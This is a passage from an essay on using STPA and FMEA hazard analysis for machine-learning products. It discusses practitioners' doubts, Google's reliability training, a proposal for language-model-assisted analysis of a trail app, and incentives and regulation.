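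Participants expected STPA to require more preparation than FMEA. It was less familiar, and a programme manager said it would need more organisation across teams and experts. One research scientist said colleagues tend to think in a line from X to Y to Z and want to fix one of those points, so they would first have to accept that the connections are more complicated. Another had said in the first part of the interview that it was hard to get people to write down a model of an entire ML system. STPA's second step requires such a model, so that step would be difficult but would also fill a gap.

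The step that explains causes received the least scrutiny. Participants expected it to be hard to limit the search for loss scenarios, but Rismani and colleagues say there was not enough time for adequate feedback.

Practitioners had doubts about using either method on products with many uses, such as image generators and large language models. Analysts can examine one use at a time, as the study of the filmmaker did, but the findings may not apply to a teacher or an advertiser. They can also start from general hazard scenarios and adapt them to a particular product. SERC (2025), an American research centre for systems engineering, used STPA to derive six such scenarios for generative AI, including one in which a user relies on the system too much or too little. Starting from these should save some work, though analysts still have to find out how people use the product.

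Participants said they would explore STPA only if they saw concrete evidence of how it worked and what it delivered. Aviation has gone further in collecting such evidence. A report from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes a joint evaluation of STPA by civil aviation authorities, with experts from Europe, Brazil and NASA. A similar evaluation for recommenders or image generators would meet the practitioners' request much better than another proof of concept.

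### Who decides what counts as harm

Rismani and colleagues called for a taxonomy of social harms, and Shelby, Rismani and others soon published one. It gives sociologists and engineers a shared vocabulary, but they still have to decide which harms matter most. In STPA, analysts write down the losses they want to prevent, so others can at least challenge that choice.

Participants also worried about who makes that choice. One ethicist said that the team applied an American perspective to products used around the world. A product manager said that people with relevant expertise are usually outside the team, so it takes time and money to find them, explain the project and involve them. Teams using STPA still have to spend that time and money, though Zanon Brenck's study of Instagram suggests that even ten interviews can change an analysis.

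Neither method can settle whether a product is good for society. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. An STPA might make it slightly safer, but would not resolve the objection that software should not classify people this way. A company needs to answer that question before it does a hazard analysis, and someone must have the authority to cancel the product.

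### Time and fast releases

Participants already had little time. One research manager described having a month to create a dataset for testing a product against hostile use. Rismani and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support ML systems, partly because of the industry's pace.

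The best reply comes from Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. In a USENIX article, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss write that STPA takes "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" and has found hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems. Those analyses took longer than the ones of the image generator, which took 10 to 12 hours each.

A small analysis can be much faster. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein, an engineer who works on Google Maps, describes a planned program for adding road closures to the map. Its developers had approved the design, but Klein asked them to spend an hour and a half on STPA first. They found about three gaps.

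In one of these gaps, the program would compare each new file of closures with the previous one and add any changes to the map. Suppose the second file includes a closure for a parade, but the program fails to add it. The third file also contains the closure, so the program finds no change and does not try again. The map then sends drivers into the parade. The program's process model is wrong because it represents the map as matching the last file, and the program gets no feedback from the map itself. A video service that removes banned videos by comparing two lists could have the same flaw.

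This example shows that STPA can be useful before anyone has written code. But Klein is enthusiastic about the method, and everyone could agree that sending drivers into a parade was a loss. A team that must first decide whether a feed narrows someone's identity would need more than 90 minutes.

Google has also loosened the method. Snover, another engineer at the company, calls the MIT version absolutist because it expects a team to solve every problem, and says commercial software needs something more practical. Klein's team ranks loss scenarios by the number of ways they can occur and, more importantly, by the cost of preventing them. This is reasonable for outages, but it could work badly for social harms. A company might add another screen-time reminder because it is cheap, and never change the engagement metric that makes the reminder necessary.

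A team that releases updates quickly could keep its control structure and re-examine only the parts that an update affects. If it replaced the image model, for example, it would return to the UCAs about filter thresholds. This should take much less work than starting again, but none of the studies of feeds or image generators followed a product through an update to check this.

### Learning to do it

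One product manager interviewed thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to use these methods. Google has instead tried to train its existing engineers, as Holthaus describes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*. It began in 2021 with a class of 40. Trainees found examples such as the crash of the Mars Polar Lander interesting but could not see how they applied to software. The tyre and operation examples used in the interviews may likewise have made both methods seem less relevant to ML than they are.

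Google then ran a two-day workshop on control structures. Each of the seven participants brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to help. Participants also found it hard to choose the right level of detail. A later three-day workshop covered all of STPA using an example from Google. It filled up within days, but only about half of the people who registered came, and most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

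Holthaus reports that Google responded with 30- and 60-minute tutorials and began building a self-study course, in which engineers watch a video about each step and then complete it for their own system. The course is meant to let them start the analysis before an expert joins. This may help, but so far Google's experience mostly supports the practitioners' concern. Its trainees had access to experts and were learning the method to prevent outages, which was already part of their job. An ethics team would have to teach it to colleagues with less reason to learn it.

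### Help from a language model

Hong and colleagues propose using a language model to reduce the time and expertise that STPA requires. Their 2025 position paper illustrates the approach with an example but does not test it with developers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails through ChatGPT. The app is a simple recommender, but the analysts were academics working from an existing product, and they assumed it would grow beyond its current form.

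They changed STPA in two ways. First, they considered people and hazards outside the usual system boundary, such as local businesses near a trail. Second, they used the hazards to design new controls, because the app had few to analyse.

| Stage | What the model does | Result for the trail app | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | Suggests stakeholders, their values and their losses | 20 stakeholders and 145 losses | Choose which stakeholders to analyse |
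| Hazards | Lists hazards for each loss and helps merge similar ones | 1,159 hazards, merged into 50 | Supervise how broad each merged hazard is |
| Control structure | Suggests controllers that could prevent or limit each hazard | 10 to 15 designs per hazard | Judge, change and combine the designs, then draw the structure |
| UCAs and loss scenarios | Works through a checklist for a control action | An analysis of one control action, changing the language model or its prompts | Decide whether to revise the controllers |

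One of the 50 hazards was that the app had no central dashboard for monitoring its performance and users' feedback. The analysts added a dashboard with automated alerts. They then looked at what could go wrong when data scientists change the language model behind the app. The scientists might upgrade too early because they trust the new version without checking how it works with the trail database, or act too late because they have too much data to look through.

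This made the analysts realise that their monitoring plan was naive, because nothing ensured that the operator would look at the dashboard, or keep looking after too many false alarms. They added a process for eliminating false alarms and made someone responsible for checking in with the operator every month. This is the most persuasive part of the example, because testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed that the operator might ignore the dashboard.

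The hazards are less convincing. Leveson and Thomas recommend at most about seven to ten hazards and advise against naming a missing or broken component in them, but the dashboard hazard names one. Another hazard, that the app does not support customisation, nearly restates the loss it leads to, "lack of personalization". The most striking hazard was that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. The analysts say they would not have thought of it without a systematic analysis, but they did not include it among the three hazards they designed controllers for.

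The model analysed the losses for hazards in a few minutes for less than $2, not counting the time people need to check the results. Reading 1,159 hazards at 30 seconds each would take almost ten hours, nearly as long as one of Rismani's whole analyses of the image generator. The model can merge similar hazards first, but then someone has to check that no important hazard was lost.

Hong and colleagues recognise much of this. They found that the analysis could quickly become unmanageable, and they warn that developers might rely too heavily on the model or do the analysis superficially. They want developers to judge severity and choose the focus, and safety experts to join selectively. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably write better lists. The proposal still needs a trial in which developers use it on their own product and experts check what the developers missed.

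### Incentives

Analysis that takes fewer resources will not help much if a company does not want the results. Participants said that product teams earn recognition for launches and research teams for publications. An ethics analyst said their work did not bring in revenue and could hold up a launch. A research scientist said a product team may agree that an assessment is worthwhile but still decline it because it does not count towards the team's performance.

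Neither STPA nor FMEA solves this problem. Rismani and colleagues note that safety engineering spread through the car and medical device industries alongside regulation and organisational change. Hong and colleagues hope that lower effort, visible benefits and an appeal to developers' sense of responsibility will change habits. Regulation seems more promising, because it can make a launch depend on the analysis. The risk assessments under the European Union's Digital Services Act are a start, although the act does not require platforms to use STPA.

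### Where companies use STPA

Google's reliability engineers have a stronger incentive to use STPA, since outages cost the company money and preventing them is their job. Slides from a March 2026 workshop, published by MIT (2026), teach the method using the example of a software service that returns errors. The losses in the example are lost revenue, loss of brand trust, failure to comply with the law, and injury or death. An October 2025 Google talk, with slides published by USENIX (2025), uses the same kind of service.

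Some social harms could enter such an analysis indirectly. Job adverts that discriminate illegally would threaten legal compliance, and the pictures that led Google to suspend part of Gemini threatened the company's brand. But a legal feature that takes up more of people's evenings than they intended, without prompting complaints, would not clearly cause any of the four losses and might even increase revenue.

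There appears to be no public account from 2025 or 2026 of a company using STPA on its own recommender or image generator. The articles and talks on Google's STAMP and STPA page concern software reliability, and two of them are about Google Maps. According to MIT's *STPA for Program Management* (2025), another Google team used STPA to analyse how to run a staff training programme on generative AI, not to analyse an AI model. Slides in MIT's *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) include Google and Meta in a list of organisations, but this does not show that either company has analysed a feed. *Beyond the ML Model* comes closest because most of its authors worked at Google Research, but it was a research case study from 2023.

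Companies may do such analyses and keep them confidential, but their public safety documents show little sign of it. Mylius (2025) writes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that the companies building the most advanced AI had all published safety frameworks, but none described in detail a structured way to identify and analyse hazards.
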